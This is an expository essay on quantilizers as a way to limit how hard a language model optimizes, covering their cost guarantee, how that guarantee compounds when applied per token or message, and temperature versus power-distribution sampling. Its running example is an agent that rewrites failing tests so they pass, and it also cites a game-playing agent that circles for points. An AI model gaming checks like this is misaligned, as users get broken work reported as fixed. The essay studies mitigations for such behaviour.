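# Quantilizing a Language Model by Token, Message or Trajectory

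## What a quantilizer guarantees, and what a language model chooses

A quantilizer is a decision-making system designed to limit how hard it optimizes. It picks at random from the best few percent of the actions that a trusted source, usually people, might take, rather than always taking the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the idea in 2015 and wrote it up for a workshop at the 2016 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The reference page *Quantilization* on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the discussion, still describes it as "more of a theoretical tool" than something engineers could build.

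The design responds to a familiar problem with maximizers, systems that take whichever action scores highest. The score nearly always leaves out something people care about, and the highest-scoring action may do badly on what was left out. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market and which doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash. Smaller failures of this kind have already happened. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and maximized its points by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, never finishing the race.

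An older answer is satisficing, or accepting any action whose score is good enough. The standard objection is that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do the job, since that is a very effective way to get a good-enough score. Taylor's quantilizer draws its action from a distribution of ordinary behavior, so it will rarely build a maximizer if people would almost never respond to the task that way.

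### The definition, with an example

A quantilizer needs a base distribution B, a utility score U(a) for each action a, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. B(a) is the probability that the trusted source would take action a. The quantilizer ranks the actions from best to worst by score and adds up their base probabilities in that order until the total reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, the quantilizer keeps only enough of that action's probability to reach q. It discards everything ranked lower and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. Then it draws one action at random according to these new probabilities.

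With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the trusted source exactly. As q shrinks toward 0, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions the source has some chance of taking.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to fix a program that fails its tests. The table below lists six things the agent might do, with invented numbers. The utility score mostly rewards a passing test suite. The cost is the harm that the score leaves out, measured in the same units.

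| Action | Base probability | Utility score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the tests so that they pass | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| Find the cause of the bug and repair it | 0.19 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch the one line that crashes | 0.30 | 6 | 1 |
| Go back to last week's version | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Explain the error message and stop | 0.15 | 2 | 0 |
| Give up | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

A maximizer rewrites the tests every time and incurs a cost of 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 keeps the top two actions, whose base probabilities add up to 0.2. Dividing those probabilities by 0.2 gives rewriting the tests a probability of 0.05 and the real repair 0.95. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the full 0.01 base probability of rewriting the tests but only 0.09 of the real repair's, so the final probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9.

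| q | Probability of rewriting the tests | Expected utility | Expected cost | Base cost divided by q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.91 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 7.22 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 9.05 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 9.10 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 10 | 100 | 180 |

Going from imitation to q = 0.2 nearly doubles the expected utility, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 adds almost nothing and doubles the expected cost. At q = 0.01 the quantilizer is identical to the maximizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, similarly warns that raising the acceptable level of risk will "seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk, until (possibly sudden) failure."

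Two actions can also tie at the cutoff score. Carey lets the designer order them arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the leftover probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. The safety guarantee holds either way.

### The guarantee and why it holds

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and c(a) for the cost of that action. The proof takes two lines:

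1. For every action a, Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.
2. Therefore the expected cost Σ Q(a)c(a) is at most (1/q) × Σ B(a)c(a).

The first line follows from the construction, since an action the quantilizer keeps whole gets probability exactly B(a)/q, one it keeps in part gets less, and one it discards gets zero. The second line comes from multiplying each side by the cost and summing over all actions, which preserves the inequality as long as no cost is negative. So, as MIRI summarizes Taylor's result, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and the expected cost of relying on a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as high.

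The limit in the second line holds for every cost function, so the designer does not need to know the cost, list the ways an action could go wrong, or even suspect that rewriting the tests is an option. The worst cost function for a given quantilizer puts all of the cost on actions that the quantilizer keeps whole, and the expected cost then equals the limit. In the example, the expected cost stays below the limit for most values of q, because patching and reverting also carry some cost, and a small q removes those actions.

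The ratio bound in the first line is equivalent to the whole guarantee. Suppose a chooser took one action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If only that action had a cost, the chooser's expected cost would be more than 1/q times the base's. A guarantee that covers every possible cost function therefore requires the ratio bound to hold for every action.

This also explains why quantilizers are the best choosers of their kind. Among all choosers that obey the same ratio bound, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility. The bound gives each action an allowance of B(a)/q, and the way to get the most utility is to spend the full allowance on the best action, then on the second best, and so on until the probability runs out. Any other way of spending it leaves some allowance unused on a better action while a worse action has probability to spare, and moving that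 probability upward can only help. (Where scores tie, several choosers may share first place.)

Carey restates the result as a lower bound on performance. If true performance is utility minus cost, and the designer knows only that the average cost under the base distribution is at most k, then a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected utility minus k/q. No other chooser restricted to the same actions has a better worst case than the best quantilizer. With the numbers above and k = 1.8, the bound is 3.11 for imitation, 3.62 at q = 0.5, only 0.05 at q = 0.2, and about −9 at q = 0.1. A designer who relied only on this bound would therefore select gently, even though the example's actual costs make q = 0.2 look attractive.

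A chooser that gives any probability to an action the base distribution never takes has no guaranteed limit on its expected harm, since that action could be unlimitedly harmful without affecting the base average. Carey points out that some methods that look cautious have a similar problem. For example, a system that maximizes a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behavior still takes one action with certainty. If people very rarely take that action, the ratio of the system's probability to the base probability is enormous. The protection comes from choosing randomly among actions, so a system that always gives the same answer has little protection.

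### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proof assumes that costs are never negative. If the utility score can miss benefits as well as harms, the two may cancel out in the average cost under the base distribution. Suppose two actions each have a base probability of 1%, and one does 1,000 units of hidden harm while the other does 1,000 units of hidden good. The average cost is zero, so a bound of ten times the average is also zero. But a 0.1-quantilizer that happens to keep the harmful action and discard the beneficial one has an expected cost of 100. MIRI mentions the same weakness, saying that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Carey shows that a weaker version of the guarantee survives if hidden benefits have an upper limit, but that only pure imitation keeps any guarantee if hidden effects have no limit in either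 direction.

The base distribution also has to be safe on average, though not every choice in it has to be safe. *Embedded Agency* compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely fine and nobody has to inspect each apple. But the guarantee only limits a quantilizer's risk to a multiple of the base distribution's risk. If the trusted source causes a disaster once in a million choices, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one in ten thousand. Whether that is acceptable depends on the base distribution's risk, which is difficult to estimate. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would measure their expected error. Carey also notes that the theorem covers an exact quantilizer, while a designer usually has only samples of what people did and can train only an approximate one from them.

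Neither the definition nor the proof specifies what an action is. The six options above were whole approaches to a task, but the mathematics works just as well if the actions are keystrokes or five-year plans. This hardly matters for a system that makes one decision and stops, but it matters for a language model, which makes thousands of small decisions that add up to larger ones.

### How a language model writes

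A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text that it treats as single symbols. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way of making them. The procedure starts from individual characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and makes that pair a new symbol. Repeating this many times produces a vocabulary on the order of 10,000 tokens, in which most common words are a single token. A few paragraphs of English contain several hundred tokens.

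At each step, the model takes the history, which is everything it has seen and written so far, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one token, adds it to the history, and runs the model again. This repeats until the procedure picks a special stop token, which ends the message.

These small probabilities determine the probability of the whole message. If t₁, t₂, …, tₙ are its tokens, with the stop token last, then

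P(message | history) = P(t₁ | history) × P(t₂ | history, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | history, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Suppose the agent's message is "Run the tests", with one token per word. If the three words have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, each given the tokens before it, and the stop token then has probability 0.9, the message has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036. The formula is exact, and it does not assume that the tokens are independent, because each factor is conditional on all the earlier tokens. It also makes language models unusually convenient for this kind of theory. Comparing a chooser with its base distribution requires both drawing outputs and calculating the probability of any given output, and *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) notes that language models allow both.

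Long messages have tiny probabilities. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the message has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. A quantilizer can still handle such messages, because the ratio bound limits how much more likely an output becomes, regardless of its original probability. A deterministic chooser gives up any tight bound on that ratio, since always returning this one message would make it more than a billion times likelier than it is under the base distribution.

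A trained model is also a natural candidate for the base distribution. Baptista and colleagues describe training as fitting the model's next-token probabilities to those in a very large body of existing text, so the result approximates how people write. This doesn't settle how far the model can be trusted as a source, since people write all sorts of things.

### What could count as one choice

The agent with the failing program first writes a message with a command to run the tests, and the computer returns an error. It writes a second message to open the faulty file, a third to edit it, and a fourth to run the tests again. When they pass, it writes a short report to the user. A designer who wants to quantilize this agent has to decide on the unit of choice, which is what the quantilizer should rank and draw from.

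The smallest candidate is the token. Halfway through its edit, the agent has written "return total /", and the next token might be "count" or "length". The base distribution is the model's own list of next-token probabilities, which has about 10,000 entries, few enough for a computer to sort in full. The designer has no obvious way to score a token, because it is hard to tell what one token contributes to a working program. Blocks of tokens, such as a line of code or a sentence, are a little easier to score.

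A message is one complete output, from its first token to its stop token. Here it might be the whole edit, which a reviewer or another model could judge. There are now too many options to sort, since a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10^400 possible sequences of just 100 tokens. One has to work from samples instead, as in best-of-n sampling, which draws n messages and keeps the one with the highest score.

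A trajectory is the whole run, including all the agent's messages and everything the computer returned. At this level, the score can measure whether the program works at the end, which is what the user asked for. The base distribution has to describe complete runs by a trusted programmer or agent. But the agent does not fully control which trajectory occurs, because the computer's replies are part of it.

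The agent does control its policy, which is the rule that gives its next choice, or the probabilities of its choices, after every possible history. A policy covers situations that never come up in a given run, such as when the tests fail to start or the file is missing. For tasks with many steps, the "actions" in the theorems have to be entire policies, which is how Carey reads them.

The choice of unit changes what the ratio bound protects against. In the example, rewriting the tests was a rare approach, with a base probability of 1%. But an agent does this through messages that each look fairly ordinary, such as opening the test file and changing an expected value, and the tokens in those messages look even more ordinary. A limit of 1/q on the trajectory applies directly to the dishonest fix, whereas a limit of 1/q on each message or token applies to the steps that lead there, and the limits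 on successive steps multiply.

### Two ways to measure the distance from the base

Comparing units is easier with a single number for how far a chooser's output distribution Q has moved from the base distribution B. Two such numbers are commonly used, and both are based on the log ratio, log(Q(y)/B(y)), which measures how much more likely an outcome y is under Q than under B.

- The max divergence is the largest log ratio among the outcomes that Q can produce.
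- The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log ratio when one draws the outcomes from Q.

With base-2 logarithms, divergence is measured in bits, and each bit of max divergence allows a probability to double. Bounding the probability ratio by 1/q is therefore the same as bounding the max divergence by log(1/q). The KL divergence is the average log ratio and the max divergence is the largest, so the KL divergence never exceeds the max divergence.

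The max divergence and the KL divergence are equal for a quantilizer that keeps every action either whole or not at all. Such a quantilizer is the base distribution restricted to a set of probability q, so every outcome it can produce has the same ratio, 1/q, and both the largest and the average log ratio are log(1/q). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives a more general result for a family of divergences that includes both. The agent with q = 0.2 has moved 2.32 bits from its base by either measure. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer had to split the real repair, which then had a ratio of only about 4.7 while the dishonest fix had the full 10, so the max divergence is 3.32 bits and the KL divergence is about 2.35. Splitting a group of tied actions at the cutoff has the same effect.

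For other choosers, the KL divergence can be much smaller than the max divergence, so a small KL divergence doesn't rule out an enormous increase in the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose the base distribution produces an outcome once in a billion draws, and a chooser produces it once in a hundred but otherwise behaves just like the base. The outcome is ten million times likelier under the chooser, which is a max divergence of about 23 bits. The KL divergence is only about 0.2 bits, because it is an average over the chooser's draws and this outcome makes up only 1% of them.

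Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) found the same difference in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, which aims to limit how likely a model is to reproduce a copyrighted work, compared with a "safe" model that never had access to it. If the max divergence between the two is at most k bits, then any event, such as "the output closely resembles this poem", is at most 2^k times as likely under the model as under the safe one. The proof adds up the ratio bound over all the outputs in the event. With KL divergence, they must also assume that the log ratio rarely strays far from its average, and the bound includes an extra term for the probability that it does. In the one-in-a-billion example, that term would be at least 1%, which is the entire risk in question.

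In their definition, each choice is one complete output in response to one prompt. A later analysis, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), uses the max divergence version of this definition and observes that it guarantees no protection against a user who sends many prompts.

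## How the guarantee weakens when choices are chained

The trouble with many prompts also arises inside a single run, whenever the quantilizer's unit of choice is smaller than the run.

### The limits multiply

Suppose a run consists of T choices a₁, …, a_T, and the quantilizer makes each one with the same q, ranking the options afresh after each history h₁, …, h_T. The probability of the run is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so the ratio between the quantilizer and the base is a product too:

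Q(run)/B(run) = [Q(a₁ | h₁)/B(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [Q(a_T | h_T)/B(a_T | h_T)] ≤ (1/q)^T.

If a computer replies between choices, its replies have the same probabilities whether the quantilizer or the base is choosing, so these probabilities cancel in the ratio of a run's probabilities under the two. Multiplying by each run's cost and summing over runs, as before, shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most (1/q)^T times the base's.

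This bound cannot be improved. Suppose the top-scoring option at every step has a base probability of exactly q. The quantilizer then always takes that option, so it produces the same run with certainty, while the base produces that run with probability q^T. If only that run has a nonzero cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is exactly (1/q)^T times the base's.

Even if the quantilizer keeps the top 90% of the probability at each token, the bound allows an outcome to become about 38,000 times as likely as under the base model over 100 tokens, or roughly a paragraph. Over 1,000 tokens, that ratio has 46 digits. Three messages at q = 0.01 allow a ratio of a million. If the base model causes a disaster in one run in a million, the bound for those three messages only limits the probability of disaster to at most 1, which is true of any system.

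A designer can also start from a total ratio R and work backwards, since each of T choices must then keep a fraction q = R^(−1/T). For a total ratio of 100:

| Choices in the run | Share of probability each choice keeps | Share it discards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 78.5% |
| 20 | 79.4% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.54% | 0.46% |

Suppose a limit allows a designer to pick from the best 1% of whole runs. Under the same limit, a designer who filters each token of a 1,000-token run can discard less than half a percent of the probability at each token.

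How close a run comes to the worst case depends on whether the score favors the same behavior at every step. The agent with the failing program, for example, rewrites the tests in 1% of runs under the base. Suppose it does this in three messages. It opens the test file (base probability 0.25), changes an expected value to match the program's wrong output (0.1), and stops without going back to the bug (0.4). These probabilities multiply to 0.01. Suppose also that the score for each message is a forecast of whether the tests will pass, so the dishonest step ranks first each time.

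With q = 0.2 on each message, the first and third steps become certain because their base probabilities are above 0.2, and the probability of the second rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The agent therefore rewrites the tests in 50% of its runs, compared with 5% when the quantilizer chose among whole approaches with the same q. The 50% rate is 50 times the base probability, and the bound for three messages is 125 times.

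### Trust on average and trust after every history

The exponential bound requires only that the base is safe on average over its own complete runs. A stronger assumption removes the exponent. Suppose that after every history, however unusual, the base's expected cost for the next choice is at most e. The single-choice guarantee then applies at each step, so the quantilizer's expected cost for the next choice is at most e/q whatever has happened so far. Its expected total cost over T choices is therefore at most Te/q.

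The gap between the two bounds can be very large. Let the cost be the probability of a disaster, with e equal to one in a million, q = 0.9 and 100 tokens. The total is then at most 0.00011. Now suppose the designer knows only that the base's complete runs cause a disaster one time in 10,000, which is the same total risk. The bound becomes 38,000 times 0.0001, or 3.8, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 1.

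Any run's cost can be written as a sum over its choices, since the whole cost can be assigned to the last one. The assumption is strong because it must hold "after every possible history". Rare histories contribute almost nothing to the base's average cost, so a low average puts almost no limit on the expected cost after them. If the base reaches a certain history with probability p and its average cost per run is E, then its expected cost once it is there could be as high as E/p. A quantilizer that chooses step by step makes rare histories common. After t choices, it may have reached a history that the base would reach with a probability of only q^t.

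A careful programmer almost never types a command that wipes a disk. But if such a command is already half typed, a language model trained to predict what people write next will probably finish it, because people who type the first half usually type the second. The assumption fails here even if the model predicts human behavior perfectly. It holds only if the base acts well in situations it would hardly ever have gotten itself into, and recovers from mistakes it would hardly ever make.

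It's also much harder to check. A designer can estimate average safety by running the base many times and counting the failures, but those runs will contain almost none of the histories in question.

A user's prompt raises the same difficulty before the model has written anything. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, suggests viewing a language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt, and concludes that any guarantee is very weak. This is the E/p calculation with the prompt as the history. It is correct if one trusts only the average over everything people write, but it is very pessimistic, because any particular fifty-word request is very improbable, even one for a soup recipe. A useful guarantee for the recipe requires trusting the base after that prompt, or at least after prompts of that kind.

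A base that is safe after nearly every history doesn't help much either. Suppose it is unsafe after only a few histories, and reaches one of them in one in a million runs. With q = 0.9 and 100 tokens, the quantilizer could reach one in up to 3.8% of its runs. The bound on the risk still grows exponentially with the number of tokens, unless the designer has a separate reason to think that the score doesn't favor those histories.

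### Repeated games

Taylor had already studied quantilizers that make a series of decisions. According to MIRI's summary, she found that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games", where the agent plays the same sort of game many times.

One option is to quantilize each game separately, which brings back the factor of (1/q)^T. The other is to quantilize the whole series as a single choice. This keeps the ratio bound at 1/q, but the gain per game shrinks as the number of games grows. If the games are independent and utility in one game has a standard deviation of σ under the base, the total over T games has a standard deviation of only σ√T, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, the best 1% of series beat the average by about 2.7 of these standard deviations, or 2.7σ/√T per game. The gain is 2.7σ with one game and 0.27σ per game with 100.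 With 10,000 games it is 0.027σ per game, and the quantilizer plays almost exactly like the base.

Taylor also considered a case that avoids this problem, in which the games are independent and both utility and cost are sums over the separate games. Quantilizing each game separately multiplies that game's expected cost by at most 1/q, so it multiplies the total expected cost by at most 1/q too, however many games there are. Because earlier games don't affect the cost of the present one, a base that is safe on average in each game is equally safe after every history, so the weaker kind of trust implies the stronger kind.

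Whether a language model's choices meet this condition depends on the unit being quantilized. Conversations with different users about unrelated matters come fairly close. The trading days in MIRI's stock-market example don't, because a hundred individually harmless sales could together cause a crash. The tokens of one message are about as far from independent as choices can be. For example, the harm in "delete the backups" depends on how the words combine. Later work on quantilizers relaxes the independence assumption to cover decisions in which each step changes the situation for the next.

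### Counting selection in bits

Since ratios multiply, bits add, which makes it easy to count how much selection a run contains, at log₂(1/q) bits per choice.

| Selection | Bits per choice | Bits per run |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of whole runs | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Top 79.4% of each of 20 messages | 0.33 | 6.6 |
| Top 99.54% of each of 1,000 tokens | 0.0066 | 6.6 |
| Top 90% of each of 100 tokens | 0.15 | 15.2 |
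| Top 1% of each of 3 messages | 6.6 | 19.9 |

A 2021 post that LessWrong lists under quantilization takes these bits more literally, arguing that a quantilizer is for practical purposes a perfect optimizer whose output must fit into log₂(1/q) bits. The author counted this against quantilizers because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and had not been satisfied with the idea.

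The first half of the argument uses a fixed pseudorandom procedure to draw a long numbered list of strategies from the base. A fraction q of the list will be in the top q, so one of these should appear within a small multiple of 1/q entries. An optimizer can identify it by its number, which takes log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant. So an optimizer with that much output does at least as well as the quantilizer.

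An n-bit optimizer picks the best strategy that can be described in n bits. If the base gives every such strategy a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), for some constant c, then a quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) keeps only strategies that score at least as high as the optimizer's choice.

The first half holds for the six ways of fixing the program, but the small constant matters. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 had an expected utility of 9.05. An optimizer that picks the best of five random draws, which takes the same 2.32 bits, gets only 8.0, because there is a good chance that none of the five is in the top fifth. With twenty draws, or two more bits, it gets 9.15, but the chance that it rewrites the tests rises from 5% to 18%. Each additional bit allows twice as much harm, even though a constant number of bits may be negligible in a theorem about performance.

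The second half depends on a base that favors strategies with short descriptions, as a distribution over random computer programs does. A distribution over human behavior need not favor them, because many disastrous plans can be described in one sentence but almost nobody would carry them out.

The comparison with restricted output also fails as an objection here, because a quantilizer's safety comes from its trusted base, which a limit on output length doesn't supply. One bit is enough to answer "launch or don't launch", so if those options were fixed in advance, an optimizer with one bit of output could always choose to launch. A quantilizer with one bit, which means q = 0.5, can at most double the base's probability of launching. The two designs may still reach similar scores.

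Counting bits does help to explain why anyone would chain choices at all. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a quantilizer that draws whole outputs from a generative model and returns the best. To get log₂(1/q) bits of selection one needs around 1/q samples, and Jermyn doubts that this could compete with simply using a bigger model and training it for longer. Fifteen bits would cost some 38,000 complete drafts. A token-level quantilizer gets the same number of bits from a single draft, by sorting the vocabulary 100 times. (They may well be less useful bits, since a score for half a sentence is a poor guide to the finished message.)

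So strong selection takes a lot of compute with whole outputs and very little with tokens, but it loosens the ratio bound by the same amount either way. Jermyn concludes more broadly that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful than its base model. A commenter on the post replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a maximizer, which is easier to achieve than being safer than the base model. That seems right, but a token-level quantilizer with a harmless-looking q can lose its safety advantage over a maximizer within a paragraph of output.

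### Why milder choosers add up more slowly

When a quantilizer splits no option at the cutoff, every choice adds log(1/q), so the total after T choices is exactly T log(1/q).

A chooser can instead tilt the base, making the better options more likely and the rest less likely without discarding any. Suppose each choice has 22 equally likely options with scores from 1 to 22, so the average score under the base is 11.5. A quantilizer that drops only the worst option raises the average to 12. A tilt that makes each of the best eleven options 1.1 times as likely, and each of the rest 0.9 times as likely, raises it to 12.05, so the two methods improve scores by about the same amount.

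Over 100 choices, the quantilizer and the tilt differ greatly. Every run the quantilizer can produce is 105 times as likely as under the base. A typical run under the tilt has 55 choices from the better half and 45 from the worse half, and is only about 1.65 times as likely as under the base, because the ratios below 1 offset most of the ratios above 1. The quantilizer has no such offset because it never draws the options whose probabilities it lowered. But a run that takes a better-half option all 100 times is about 13,800 times as likely under the tilt as under the base.

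Which chooser is safer therefore depends on how rare the harm is. The table shows the worst case for each, assuming the harm occurs in the runs that the chooser favors most.

| Probability of harm in a run under the base | Worst multiple under the quantilizer | Worst multiple under the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 105 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 105 | 80 |
| 1 in a billion | 105 | 240 |

The tilt is much better at limiting ordinary harm, and worse for the very rare disasters that quantilizers were supposed to guard against.

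The best-developed theory of how such limits add up comes from differential privacy, a standard for algorithms that publish results based on personal data. It requires that the results hardly depend on any one person's data. Imola, Boninsegna and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Quantiles with Smaller Error*, state the usual definition. If datasets X and X′ differ in one person's entry, then for every set O of possible outputs of the algorithm A,

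Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ O] + δ.

With δ = 0, this is a ratio bound with e^ε in place of 1/q, and over T uses of the algorithm it grows to e^(Tε), just as 1/q grows to (1/q)^T. If we allow a small δ, we can ignore very unlikely outputs, and the total grows much more slowly. For the tilt above, the probability of any event over 100 choices is at most 100 times its base probability, plus about 1 in 90,000. Whether we can ignore that last term depends on the disaster, which might be one of the unlikely runs that the ratio bound leaves out.

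The privacy bound limits how much less likely an output can become, as well as how much more likely, because X and X′ can trade places. Quantilizers limit only the increase. An exact quantilizer makes some options impossible, so the theorems that rely on both limits don't apply to it.

The benefit of a tilt depends on the gap between its largest and smallest log ratios. If that gap is at most s for each choice, in natural logarithms, and every option stays possible, then by Hoeffding's lemma the average log ratio is at most s²/8 per choice. With s = 0.1 and 1,000 choices, the run whose probability increases most could in principle have a total log ratio of nearly 100, which corresponds to a ratio of about 10^43. The average total log ratio is at most 1.25, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.5.

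A two-sided limit of ε allows log ratios anywhere from −ε to ε, a gap of 2ε. Randomized response, in which people answer a sensitive question truthfully only some of the time, uses the whole gap. The exponential mechanism, which favors options by an exponential function of their scores, can have a gap of only ε, as *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) notes. Halving the gap cuts the s²/8 limit to a quarter. In *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, Durfee and Rogers (2019) used the smaller gap to obtain a bound for repeated use that is tighter than the best possible bound for differentially private algorithms in general. A chooser that multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the score, and then rescales, is a tilt of the same form, and the gap between its log ratios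 is the difference between its highest and lowest exponents.

In practice, a token-level quantilizer can fall between the two kinds of chooser. With two equally likely tokens and q = 0.909, it keeps all of the better one and part of the other, giving them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. These are 1.1 and 0.9 times the original probabilities, the same ratios as the tilt's. A language model often puts most of its probability on one or two tokens, so the cutoff will often split one of them. The total for an ordinary message can then be well below T log(1/q), although the worst case is unchanged.

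## Adjusting each token, and why temperature is not selection among messages

Temperature is a standard control that adjusts the probability of every token in a language model. Lowering it makes the likelier tokens likelier still. This favors likely outputs rather than useful ones, so it differs from quantilization, though it looks like a mild form of it that takes little compute. Sharpening each token's probabilities also gives different results from sharpening the probabilities of whole messages.

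### How temperature works

Sampling at temperature τ raises each of the model's next-token probabilities to the power α = 1/τ before each draw, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 raises each probability to the power 2, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at a temperature near 0 the model picks the most likely token nearly every time.

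One can also sharpen whole messages by raising the probability of each complete message to the power α and dividing once, by the sum of these powers over all complete messages. The result is called the power distribution. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling produces the same distribution.

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens, a and b, and messages of length two. The first token is a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9. After b, the two tokens are equally likely.

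| | aa | ab | ba | bb | Starts with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Temperature 0.5, token by token | 0.684 | 0.008 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.308 |
| Whole messages at power 2 | 0.777 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

At the first token, temperature adjusts only the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The power distribution also depends on the probabilities of later tokens. Most of the probability after a goes to a single message, while b leads to two messages of middling probability. Squaring shrinks the probabilities of those two messages by a larger factor.

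In general, the power distribution gives a first token v a weight of

P(v)^α × Σ P(rest | v)^α,

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the message. Temperature uses only P(v)^α. In the example, the sum is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 after a and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 after b. Temperature makes a 0.36/0.16 = 2.25 times as likely as b, and the power distribution multiplies that by 0.82/0.5 = 1.64, for a total of 3.69.

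*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) states this in terms of Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p, the Rényi entropy of order α is H = log(Σ p^α)/(1 − α). If H(a) and H(b) are the entropies of the continuations of tokens a and b, then switching from temperature to the power distribution multiplies the odds of a against b by exp((α − 1)(H(b) − H(a))). The two methods agree when the continuations of every possible next token are equally spread out. Otherwise, the power distribution favors the token whose continuations are more concentrated.

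*Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) points out that the temperature and power distributions can be arbitrarily close to total disagreement, even for messages of two tokens. Suppose the first token is *b* with probability 0.99, followed by any of a million equally likely continuations. Otherwise the first token is *a*, which has only one continuation. At power 2, temperature picks *b* 99.99% of the time, while the power distribution picks *a* 99% of the time.

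### Experiments with the power distribution

There are too many possible messages to add up the powers of their probabilities, so researchers have to approximate the power distribution. Karan and Du's sampler writes a draft at low temperature, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version. The chance of acceptance depends on the probabilities of the two versions raised to the power 4, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step is to turn each version into the other. The sampler repeats this rewriting step ten times for every 192 tokens it adds.

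They tested three small open models on MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
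| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 |

The power distribution did better than low temperature in every row, and for two of the three models on a fourth test, which measured general helpfulness. But low temperature alone produced more than half of the improvement in every row except the last. The sampler also generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on the math problems.

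Later samplers are much faster. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates several candidates in parallel at temperature 1/α and weights each one by the product of all the sums that the temperature procedure divided by along the way. A candidate loses weight whenever the model's next-token probabilities are spread out, which makes up for the information temperature leaves out. When the weights become too uneven, the sampler drops low-weight candidates and copies high-weight ones. In the paper's tests with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 71.5% on MATH500 and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du's method scored 70.6% and took 28 times as long as ordinary sampling.

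Zhou and colleagues kept the rewriting method but restarted at points where the model's uncertainty jumps, since the approach to a problem is more likely to be set there. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a difficult math competition, Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.0% with ordinary sampling, 5.7% with low temperature and 9.4% with their sampler. On GPQA, the three methods scored within a point of one another.

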